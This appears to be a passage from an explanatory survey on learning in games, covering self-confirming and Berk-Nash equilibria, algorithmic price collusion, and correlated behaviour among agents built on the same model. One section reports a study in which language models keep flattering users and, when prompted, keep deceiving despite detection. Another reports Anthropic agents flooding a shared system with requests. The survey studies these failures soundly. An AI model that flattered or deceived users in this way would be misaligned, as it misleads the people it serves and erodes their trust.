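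Learners with low regret in the basic sense reach only coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser version in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the mediator's instruction. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave a rule that reaches the stricter version. Under this rule, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing another action every time it chose its current one. It switches to the other action with a probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise stays put. When everyone follows the rule, the long-run frequencies of joint play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies may keep moving within the set, and play in any one round need not resemble an equilibrium. In zero-sum games, even basic no-regret learning brings each player's average behaviour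 close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the frequencies approach one half, although neither player needs to predict the other.

A learner can have low regret and still earn little. Regret is calculated by holding the other players' past moves fixed, which is the same assumption a naive learner makes. For example, after ten rounds of mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, the learner has earned 30 but has a regret of 10, because constant defection would have earned 40 if tit-for-tat had not retaliated. With the payoffs used here, every act of cooperation adds exactly 1 to the regret of not having defected throughout, so a no-regret learner must almost always defect. Two such learners end up earning about 1 each per round. An opponent that understands the learning rule can also exploit it.

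*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that a large class of simple learning rules cannot reach Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on its own payoffs and on how everyone is playing, but not on the other players' payoffs. No uncoupled rule in which players adjust their strategies smoothly and without randomness is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

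Matching pennies helps show why. Suppose player 2 plays heads with probability one half. Player 1 is then indifferent between heads and tails, so any probability p of playing heads is a best response. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, some payoffs for player 2 would make the current strategies an equilibrium, and player 1 should then keep p fixed. Because player 1's rule ignores player 2's payoffs, it must also keep p fixed when p is not the equilibrium value, so it does not correct the error. The same is true of player 2, and the two can keep circling the equilibrium without settling.

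Rules that use memory and random search can escape this limit. In one family of rules, developed by Foster and Young, each player keeps a hypothesis about the others, tests it against their play and picks a new one at random when it fails. Play is then close to equilibrium most of the time, but the search can be extremely slow. Hart and Mansour (2010) proved in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that for uncoupled procedures in general, the number of rounds needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. However, players can approximate a correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially.

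## Wrong models that further play does not correct

Kalai and Lehrer's players can reach equilibrium while holding false beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Such a belief can be harmful if it is the reason nobody tries the action. The mistake then lowers the agent's payoff in every round, and the agent never sees evidence against it. An agent with a misspecified model may see the evidence and still fail to learn from it, because none of its hypotheses matches what it sees.

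### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a simple example, player 1 can pass, which gives both players 1, or make an offer. Player 2 can respond to an offer by sharing, which gives both players 3, or by keeping, which gives player 1 nothing and player 2 a payoff of 2. Player 2 would share, since 3 is more than 2, but player 1 expects it to keep and so passes every time. Because player 1 never makes an offer, neither player sees anything that contradicts player 1's belief. More rounds do not correct it, and each player earns 1 per round instead of 3. This can happen even if player 1 is uncertain. If it thinks player 2 would share with probability p, it expects to earn 3p from an offer, so it keeps passing whenever p is below one third.

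*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) named this situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about the rest of the game.

The players in the example could reach the same outcome through a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 really would keep. Player 2 loses nothing by planning to keep as long as no offer comes. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, point out that in every two-player game, a Nash equilibrium can produce the same outcome as a self-confirming one, provided the players are right about chance events and each role has a single belief. With three or more players, a self-confirming equilibrium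 can lead to an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces, because two players may disagree about how a third would react. Even where the outcomes coincide, Fudenberg and Levine find the self-confirming account more sensible because it requires only an undiscovered mistake, not a player who is prepared to hurt itself.

One example concerns inflation. A central bank chooses high or low inflation, and the public responds with high or low unemployment. The bank values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment would be low either way, so low inflation would give the bank 3. A bank that believes low inflation causes high unemployment expects only 1 from it, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2. The opposite error is easier to discover, because a bank that wrongly expects a new policy to work will adopt it and see it fail.

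The example oversimplifies the history. Sargent, Williams and Zha argued that a self-confirming equilibrium cannot adequately explain either the rise of American inflation in the 1970s or its fall in the 1980s. They argued that policymakers learned slowly from data that accumulated even while inflation was high. Many real agents in such traps also get evidence that slowly corrects their models, so the practical question is how long they stay trapped.

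Laboratory experiments indicate roughly how large these losses are. In ultimatum bargaining, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the proposal or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Responders who reject a low offer know how much they are giving up, but proposers cannot see their own losses because they do not know which other offers the responder would have accepted. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' losses were three to five times as large as the responders'. The participants typically played only about ten rounds, too few to make much experimenting worthwhile.

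An agent can sometimes correct a wrong model by reasoning instead of observing. If player 1 knew player 2's payoffs and trusted player 2 to pursue them, player 1 could work out that player 2 would share. But player 1 would then be relying on a model of what player 2 wants and how well it reasons, and either part of that model could also be wrong.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

A self-confirming belief is wrong only about things the agent has not seen. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to agents with misspecified models, whose beliefs can be wrong about things they see every day. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief gives weight only to those of its available models that best fit the data its own play produces. For a player without private information, the misfit of a model θ is

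K(θ) = Σ σ(x) Σ Q(y | x) ln [ Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ]

where the first sum runs over the player's actions x and the second over the possible consequences y. Here σ(x) is how often the player takes action x, Q is the true probability of each consequence given how the others play, and Q_θ is its probability according to the model. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

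For example, if a partner cooperates 80 per cent of the time and a model predicts 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. After 50 rounds, the observed moves will typically be more than 10,000 times as likely under the truth as under the model. Bayesian updating therefore eliminates all models except those with the smallest misfit, even if every model is false. Because σ(x) weights the sum, errors about actions the player never takes add nothing to the misfit.

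Suppose a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma plays against tit-for-tat but assumes that its partner cooperates with the same probability p in every round. Defection is the best response to any value of p, so the learner always defects. Tit-for-tat defects in return from the second round on, and the learner's estimate of p falls towards zero. The model then predicts the partner's moves accurately, but the learner earns 1 a round instead of the 3 it would earn from steady cooperation.

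Player 1 in the offer game could have imagined the truth, and a single offer would have revealed it. The learner here has no hypothesis in which its own conduct makes a difference. (Esponda and Pouzo's players believe that their environment is stationary, and the theory sets aside the effect of one player's actions on another's later play. The example applies their definition to the learner alone and treats tit-for-tat as its environment.)

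People seem to make a similar mistake. *Whither Game Theory?* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016) reports an estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of laboratory participants always defect in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, even when the payoffs and the chance of further rounds should favour cooperation. In one study that added noise to the game, constant defectors earned substantially less than people who played tit-for-tat. How people played did not correlate with how generously they divided money in a separate task. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that people find it hard to learn which strategies pay.

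Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may also keep changing. In their example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. It believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but none of the lines it considers passes through both points. While it charges 2, its best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so it raises the price. While it charges 10, every line that fits predicts a revenue of between 54 and 60 at the low price, so it cuts the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges the low price 35 times out of 36.

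### Flattery and deception as stable mistakes

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models, asking why they keep flattering users despite training against it. Their agent either agrees with a user's mistaken claim or corrects it. A rater then approves of agreement with probability s and of correction with probability h. The agent's model has a single parameter, θ. The agent assumes that the rater approves of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a rater who usually approves of both. If the agent agrees in a share π of cases, its best-fitting θ is πs + (1 − π)(1 − h), and it prefers to agree when this is above one half.

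Suppose the agent gets approval 80 per cent of the time when it corrects (h = 0.8) and 60 per cent of the time when it agrees (s = 0.6), so correction is the better choice. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, infers that correction would get 40 per cent, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects also has no reason to change. An agent that starts out agreeing more than three quarters of the time drifts towards always agreeing. If h is 0.4 and s is 0.3, approval is rare whatever the agent does, so each response makes the other look better and the agent alternates between them. Correction is the only possible outcome only when h is above one half and s is below it. An agent with a correct model would choose correction whenever h was larger than s.

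In a second model, deception earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is detected, while honesty earns 10. Deception earns more on average only if the probability of detection is below 0.45. An agent whose model rules out probabilities above 0.1 will go on deceiving however often it is caught, because its estimate can never rise past 0.1.

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the smallest version of GPT-5. Each made 50 choices per run and could see its ten most recent results. The language models were reliably honest where the theory predicts it. Their behaviour varied widely between runs when both responses usually won approval, and they switched most often when neither did. A simpler rule could also explain the switching, since an agent that repeats a response after approval and drops it after disapproval would do the same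 without any model of the rater. In the deception test, the system prompt told each language model what to believe about the risk. Those prompted to be overconfident deceived nearly every time, even as detection became certain. This shows that an instruction can outweigh ten rounds of contrary evidence, but it is weak evidence that language models hold such fixed beliefs without the prompt.

The theory covers a single agent in a stationary environment, so it applies to interactions between agents only when the other party's behavior stays fixed. A rater that became stricter as it noticed the flattery would change s and h while the agent was still learning them.

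### The cost of misjudging preferences

Some agents have to plan in advance and get little chance to revise. An autonomous racing car, for example, needs an overtaking policy before the race begins. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) study players who know their own costs, guess what the others want, solve the resulting game and play their part of the solution. The game-to-real gap is the cost a player incurs minus the cost it predicted.

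Suppose two firms' efforts reinforce each other. Firm 1 chooses an effort x₁ and earns x₁(w x₂ + e₁) − x₁²/2, where e₁ is its standalone return per unit of effort and w is the strength of the link between the firms. Its best response is x₁ = w x₂ + e₁. Firm 2's payoff has the same form. Let w be 0.9, e₁ be 1 and e₂ be 0.9, and suppose each firm wrongly assumes that the other's e equals its own. Firm 1 solves x = 0.9x + 1 and chooses 10. Firm 2 solves x = 0.9x + 0.9 and chooses 9. Firm 1 expects to earn 50 but earns 41, while firm 2 expects 40.5 and earns 48.6. If w is 0.99, the same misjudgement leads firm 1 to expect 5,000 and earn 4,010.

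Ferguson and colleagues prove that in games of this type, any disagreement between the players' guesses, however small, can produce an arbitrarily large gap for every player in some network of interactions. Loops in which influence circulates at almost full strength are especially vulnerable. Misjudging the player who is best connected by the usual measures does not always do the most harm.

The measure is a better guide to disappointment than to avoidable loss. If firm 1 in the first example had known that firm 2 would choose 9, it would have chosen 9.1 and earned 41.4, only 0.4 more than it did. Most of the gap of 9 arises because the firm expected earnings that no choice of its own could have produced. The shortfall still matters if the firm has already spent the money it expected.

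### Misjudged rationality

An agent that knows what the others want must also judge how well they pursue it. Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level plays the best response to the level directly below.

The usual test is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player 22, and a level-3 player 15. If everyone reasons without limit and knows that everyone else does, they all pick 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites the original experiment, in which people's first guesses instead clustered near 37. With an average of 37, the target is about 25, so the level-2 guess comes close, and the equilibrium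 guess of 0 does worse than the level-1 guess of 33. The best player in this game reasons only one step further than the others, because reasoning further produces a guess that is too low to win.

Quantal response describes players who choose better actions more often but not always. In its usual form, a player picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the noisy play of the others. Fudenberg and Levine note that random responses fit experimental data better than exact ones, and that they are also harder for an opponent to exploit.

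In the offer game with λ = 1, player 2 shares with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73. An offer therefore gives player 1 about 2.2 on average, well above the 1 it gets by passing. If passing gave 2.5 instead, a player 1 that assumed player 2 was perfectly rational would expect 3 from an offer. It would make the offer and average 2.2, about 0.3 less per round than it would get by passing.

Shallow reasoning and noise need different corrections. People in a group reason to different depths, and Teo argues that raising a language model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, does not reproduce this mix. It only spreads the answers around a single depth. A developer who tests an agent against people simulated this way may match the spread of human choices and still mispredict how people will respond.

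### What language models expect of other players

Several studies bear on whether language models overestimate human rationality. Teo reports that Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) gave people and frontier models versions of the two-thirds game, and that the models guessed around 18 while people guessed 37. A guess of 18 is right if the others average 27. It is too low against people but could be sensible against other language models, so the number alone does not prove a mistake. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used the same game and reached the conclusion in its title. The findings are compatible because a model can consider people less rational than itself and still overestimate their rationality.

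Teo's own experiments tested whether models revise their expectations during a game. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. A player therefore loses 0.6 by contributing a token, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. People typically start by giving about half and then give less over time. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size. The models also did not defect in the last round when the prompt explicitly identified it. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and stick to it.

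All of these models came from one family, Qwen 2.5, and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the conclusion does not extend well to other models. Teo also describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that ran 25 models through 38 games and found that they did collapse into defection in the last round of a finite game. It also found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models, so a measurement on one model is a poor guide to the others.

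Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games. In Teo's summary, a capable model did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and badly in battle of the sexes, where the players have to coordinate. They studied GPT-4, a 2023 model, most closely. Kang groups their work with other experiments in which small changes to the prompt or the opponent were enough to disrupt cooperation between models.

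Even a correct prediction helps only if the agent acts on it. Kang's evidence that language models' choices fail to match their stated probabilities comes from Yamin and colleagues (2026), who studied probabilistic decision tasks. Ge and colleagues (2026) found that choices between risky options departed greatly from expected-payoff maximisation, by an amount that depended on the prompt and the model. If this is also true in games, asking an agent what it expects its opponent to do will not reliably reveal the opponent model that drives its play. An auditor could find the stated predictions accurate and the behaviour exploitable. Both studies concern decisions under risk, and how far the gap extends to predictions about other players remains to be shown.

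None of these measurements covers the frontier models of late 2026. The results on GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 are the riskiest to generalize to them, and Affonso's benchmark already contradicts one of those results. The evidence that beliefs and choices diverge is more recent. The tendency to play closer to equilibrium than people do is more likely to persist, because Teo finds it in several studies and it appears to grow with capability. But a stronger model may also know more about how people play and could correct for this tendency. The self-confirming and Berk-Nash results depend only on what an agent can observe and which hypotheses it considers, not on which model it runs on.

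### Exploration and its price

In the offer game, player 1 can test its belief about player 2 by making one offer, which lowers its payoff by at most 1. Suppose player 2 always answers in the same way, and player 1 values each round at δ times the one before. A trial offer is then worthwhile if player 1 believes the probability that player 2 will share is above (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). This threshold is one third for an agent that cares only about the present round and about 5 per cent when δ is 0.9. A patient agent will therefore test some beliefs that an impatient one will not, but for any δ below 1, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not experiment.

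Fudenberg and Levine simulated a similar choice in their 2009 paper. An agent could keep a familiar policy worth 0 or try a new one that yielded either 1 or −1 each time. When the new policy averaged 0.2 but the agent expected −0.2, an agent with a δ of 0.5 never tried it. An agent with a δ of 0.9 used it about half the time, with early rounds weighted more heavily. When the new policy averaged 0.5 but the agent expected −0.5, neither agent tried it, although they had more to gain.

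Small experiments can mislead when a better outcome requires several parties to change together. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. When one country occasionally refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and the country that refused gets nothing. Monopolies therefore appear essential. But if both countries refused at once, which neither can test alone, the investor would still invest in both, and the combined benefit to country and investor would rise from 3 to 4 per country.

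Exploration also doesn't help much when the model is misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo stress that a misspecified agent's beliefs can stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting. The learner that models tit-for-tat as a coin is an example. Suppose it cooperates at random in one round out of ten. Tit-for-tat then also cooperates in one round out of ten, always one round later. The learner averages 0.3 when it cooperates and 1.3 when it defects, just as it would against a coin with a 10 per cent chance of cooperating. When it cooperates in a single round and then defects, it loses 1 immediately but gains 3 in the next round, because its partner is then cooperating. Its model cannot represent this delayed effect, so it attributes the gain to chance. To learn the effect, it needs a model that includes its own earlier moves. It must also cooperate for several rounds in a row to learn the value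 of lasting cooperation.

An agent loses most by experimenting when the other agent reacts to the experiment. Suppose an agent has been cooperating with its partner and wants to know whether the partner would tolerate defection. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, the agent can defect from then on and earn 4 a round instead of 3. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, defecting once and then cooperating again earns 4 and then 0, whereas cooperating in both rounds would have earned 6. If the partner plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, the test reveals the partner's strategy but permanently ends its cooperation, and the agent earns 2 less in every later round.

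Running this test can still be rational. If the partner must be either an unconditional cooperator or a grim-trigger player, and δ is 0.9, defecting once raises the agent's expected payoff whenever it puts the probability of grim trigger below about 37 per cent. An agent that correctly puts it at 35 per cent will end cooperation in 35 per cent of its partnerships and still gain on average. The risk is smaller in a large population where partners change often than among agents that deal with the same few counterparts, because the partner that retaliates is not the one the agent meets next.

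The problem is worse when both agents explore. Two grim-trigger agents that each defect at random in 1 per cent of rounds have only a 13 per cent chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. Between two tit-for-tat agents, one stray defection starts a cycle of alternating retaliation, in which each averages 2 a round instead of 3 until another stray move interrupts it. Neither agent can tell random exploration from deliberate defection, and each takes the other's retaliation as further evidence of hostility.

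## Accidental steering of a shared system

An agent with a wrong belief about a partner can lose the benefits of cooperation. Agents can also do harm through a shared system, such as a fishery, a computer network or a market, without holding any beliefs about one another. Each agent's action is safe alone, but together the actions exceed a limit, and no agent's model includes their combined effect.

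### Two models of a shared limit

Manheim describes this mechanism with two simple models. In the first, group over-optimisation, several agents raise the same metric. Up to a limit a, the metric and the goal are equal. Beyond it, the goal equals a minus the metric, so raising the metric further lowers the goal. No agent can reach the limit alone. If the limit is 10 and three agents can each add 4, two of them acting together bring both the metric and the goal to 8. When the third joins, the metric rises to 12 and the goal falls to 10 − 12 = −2. An agent that had tested its action alone, or alongside one other agent, would have found that the metric and the goal were equal.

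In the second model, catastrophic threshold failure, each agent i controls its own variable x_i and uses it as its metric. All the agents share one goal, which depends on the sum S of their contributions:

G = b + S when S ≤ T, and G = b − S when S > T

where b is a constant and T is the threshold. Take four agents, a threshold of 10 and b = 0. If each contributes 2, the goal stands at 8. If each contributes 3, it stands at −12. The steps in between are as follows.

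| Agents contributing 3 (the rest contribute 2) | Total | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | −11 |
| 4 | 12 | −12 |

The first two agents to move from 2 to 3 make everybody better off. When the third does the same, it makes everybody worse off by 21, although past experience would have led it to expect a gain of 1. Once all four contribute 3, an agent that goes back to 2 improves the goal only from −12 to −11, while its own metric drops by a third.

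The agents in this model fail because none can see the others' variables. Better motives would not help, since the agents are already collaborating. Manheim adds that uncoordinated agents will tend to manipulate different factors, because a factor that nobody else is manipulating is usually easier and more rewarding to push. As a result, no agent has data on the total effect. One of Manheim's examples is academic research, where scientists competing to publish keep finding new ways to loosen statistical standards.

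Both models show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The sudden drop at the threshold is an assumption. If the goal declined gradually, agents that monitored it would get some warning.

### The Amazon price spiral

A well-known accident of this kind involved only two agents, and neither was learning. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that a seller named profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two factors is 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 27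 per cent a cycle.

The prices Eisen recorded allow a check. The middle column below shows the results of applying the two factors in turn, starting from profnath's first recorded price.

| | Calculated | Recorded by Eisen |
|---|---|---|
| profnath, first day | starting point | $1,730,045.91 |
| bordeebook, next day | $2,788,232 | nearly $2.8 million |
| Gap between the sellers, next day | $4,740 | within $5,000 |
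| bordeebook, end of that day | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| bordeebook, peak on 18 April | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

The calculated peak is within $35 of the recorded one. It comes ten cycles after bordeebook's first-day price, which fits a CNN report, quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same peak and rounded versions of the same factors. Both reports draw on Eisen, so the arithmetic is the better confirmation. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. At one cycle a day, the price would take about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak.

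Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, but neither accounted for a rival that changed its price in response. If the rival always charged $100, profnath's rule would give $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and those prices would not change. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. He thinks bordeebook probably did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more to cover the cost.

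Manheim cites the case alongside the threshold model, but it doesn't fit that model closely. The sellers' prices kept rising because the product of their two factors was above 1, and would have done so from any starting price, whereas in the threshold model contributions add up until they cross a limit. The case resembles the model in that neither seller's rule included the quantity that mattered, here the product. The harm was slight, as the sellers only lost a realistic chance of selling the book for some weeks.

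### Pricing algorithms that ignore competitors

The two booksellers at least reacted to each other. Sellers can also push prices up together while ignoring each other completely. Many pricing systems work by experiment: they try a price, record the sales and estimate how demand depends on that price. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two such sellers whose true demand also depends on the rival's price. For seller 1 it is

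d₁ = 0.48 − 0.9 p₁ + 0.6 p₂

and seller 2's has the same form. Production costs nothing. The Nash equilibrium, or competitive, price is 0.40, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 0.80.

When both sellers charge 0.40, each sells 0.36 units and earns 0.144. If seller 1 alone tries 0.50, its sales fall to 0.27 and its profit to 0.135. If both happen to try 0.50, each sells 0.33 and earns 0.165. Seller 1 looks only at its own price and sales, so in the second case it concludes that raising its price by 0.10 loses 0.03 units, when doing so alone would lose 0.09, and its customers appear a third as sensitive to price as they are.

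The long-run price therefore depends on how strongly the sellers' price experiments are correlated, as an online appendix by Hansen and colleagues (2020) illustrates. If past prices are uncorrelated, each seller correctly estimates the slope of demand at 0.9. The rival's average price only shifts the intercept, and both sellers end up at 0.40 even though their models are wrong. If past prices are perfectly correlated, each seller estimates a slope of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Its best price then appears to be 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the price a monopolist selling both products would charge.

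Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, had already found that sellers of this kind can settle at a wide range of prices. Their sellers fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales. Sellers who know the slope of the line and estimate only its intercept reach the competitive price. Sellers who know the intercept and estimate only the slope reach the joint-monopoly price, because they attribute the whole shortfall in sales to their own price. For example, if the intercept is 0.48 and every seller charges 0.40 and sells 0.36, each estimates a slope of (0.48 − 0.36)/0.40 = 0.3. If the sellers estimate both numbers, the final price depends on where they start and can be above or below the competitive price.

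Hansen and colleagues explain how sellers' price experiments can become correlated without anyone arranging it. Their sellers use a standard algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB). It scores each price by adding the average profit earned at that price so far to a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price. The seller then charges the price with the highest score. Suppose there are two prices, high and low, and demand doesn't vary randomly. Each seller tries both prices once in the first two rounds. Whether they tried them in the same order or in opposite orders, their records are now identical, so they charge the same price in every later round. From then on, neither sees what it would earn by undercutting the other. Because charging high together pays more than charging low together, the share of rounds at the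 low price shrinks to zero.

These sellers are playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which a no-regret learner would almost always defect. UCB has low regret when its payoffs do not depend on another learner, but low regret is not guaranteed when it competes with one. Two identical naive learners can therefore end up cooperating.

Random variation in demand breaks the pattern because it makes the sellers' records differ. In simulations with 91 possible prices and two million rounds, the median final price was 0.47 in the noisiest markets and 0.75 in the least noisy. The two sellers' final prices were within one cent of each other in 3 per cent of the noisiest runs and 69 per cent of the least noisy. When the sellers instead chose a random price in 1 per cent of rounds, prices stayed near 0.41 at every noise level. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) proves a more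 general result for the prisoner's dilemma: matching deterministic algorithms always settle on the high price, algorithms whose randomness fades sometimes do, and algorithms that never stop randomising never do in the long run.

Later studies differ on how far the problem extends. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that prices can rise even if the sellers' initial experiments are independent. If the sellers start with similar average prices, all above or all below the competitive price, they then adjust their prices in the same direction. This makes their prices correlated, and the correlation persists. In simulations fitted to the Boston rental market, the same process raised rents above the competitive level.

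Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate. The main difference is that Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting after an initial phase. Which assumption fits real firms better is an empirical question. In Wu and Zeevi's setting, a seller whose model includes its rivals' prices also earns strictly more than one whose model ignores them, so a profit-seeking firm would want to correct its model.

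The field evidence is suggestive at best. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed Amazon prices for 830 products, comparing the two leading sellers of each. The two prices were almost uncorrelated for many products and moved almost in step for many others. Products with steadier demand had more closely correlated prices, and their leading sellers charged more relative to other sellers, as the theory predicts. But Hansen and colleagues could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, and they do not claim that their mechanism caused the pattern.

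### Is it collusion, and is it a failure?

In ordinary collusion, firms agree on a high price or sustain one by threatening to punish whoever undercuts it. The sellers in Douglas and colleagues' work do neither, because they do not know that a competitor exists. American antitrust law often requires evidence of intentional coordination, and these sellers would provide none. Some economists still use "collusion" for any price above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the word this way, but acknowledges that collusion in the strict sense requires several firms to sustain the price jointly through their behaviour.

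Accidental steering can be hard to distinguish from deliberate steering when firms choose their algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that predict what each customer will pay. In this model, a firm will sometimes reject the most accurate prediction model for one whose errors are more correlated with its competitor's, and customers are always worse off when the errors are more correlated. The resulting prices might look accidental even though they result from the firms' choice of correlated models.

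Whether high prices count as a failure depends on who bears the harm. At a price of 0.80, each seller in the example earns 0.192, a third more than at the competitive price, while customers pay twice as much and buy a third less. The sellers have moved a shared market into a state that neither anticipated and that harms their customers. Because the sellers gain, this outcome fits Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion better than Manheim's definition of failure.

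The sellers are still making a mistake. If seller 2 charges 0.80, seller 1's best response is about 0.53, which would earn it 0.256 instead of 0.192. In Hansen and colleagues' least noisy simulations, sellers earned only 81 per cent of what they could have made against their rival's actual prices. Neither seller discovers the mistake, because each one's model is the best fit to its own data, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The error can raise profits when both sellers make it, but from other starting points, Cooper and colleagues' sellers end up below the competitive price, where the same kind of model reduces their profits.

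### Agents built on the same model

Identical pricing algorithms move together because they process similar records in the same way. Copies of a language model can also move together, even though they have far more actions to choose from. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same moment to write a game together. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent to create something impressive, and more than half built one of the same two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled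 on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Another experiment gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Requesting this often may get a single agent's job in sooner, but when many agents do it, they use up the capacity they are competing for. Anthropic gives these figures for one run and does not state how many jobs the system could have handled, so they measure the volume of requests better than the work lost.

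Independent mistakes partly cancel, because some agents ask for too much while others ask for too little. Identical agents in the same situation tend to err in the same direction. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) expresses this as a formula. Suppose each of N agents uses a resource with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. Total demand then has a variance of

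N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With 100 agents and p = 0.5, average demand is 50. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is 5, and demand exceeds a capacity of 60 about 2 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices raises the standard deviation to 16.5, so demand often exceeds 60. If the agents all make the same choice, demand is either 0 or 100, and the system overloads half the time. Adding agents doesn't solve this. With 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is only 1 per cent of average demand, but with a correlation of 0.1 it is still about 32 per cent.

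Correlated errors also limit how much a group of agents can know. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. At that correlation, ten agents provide as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters, or 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68). A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. The correlation varied across the four model families in the average and was 0.83 for Mistral models and 0.59 for Llama models.

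The problem may persist with more capable models. In the minority game, players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win, so a line of reasoning fails when most players follow it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found that a frontier model's advantage declined as more of the players used it. The correlation between the frontier agents' choices was consistent with herding as the cause. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

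### Limits, visible totals and varied agents

The most direct remedy is a limit on each agent. In the four-agent example, a cap of 2.5 each keeps the total at or below 10, whatever the agents believe. But setting the right cap requires knowing the threshold and the number of agents. A fifth agent with the same cap could bring the total to 12.5, and Manheim notes that people often discover such constraints only after something has failed.

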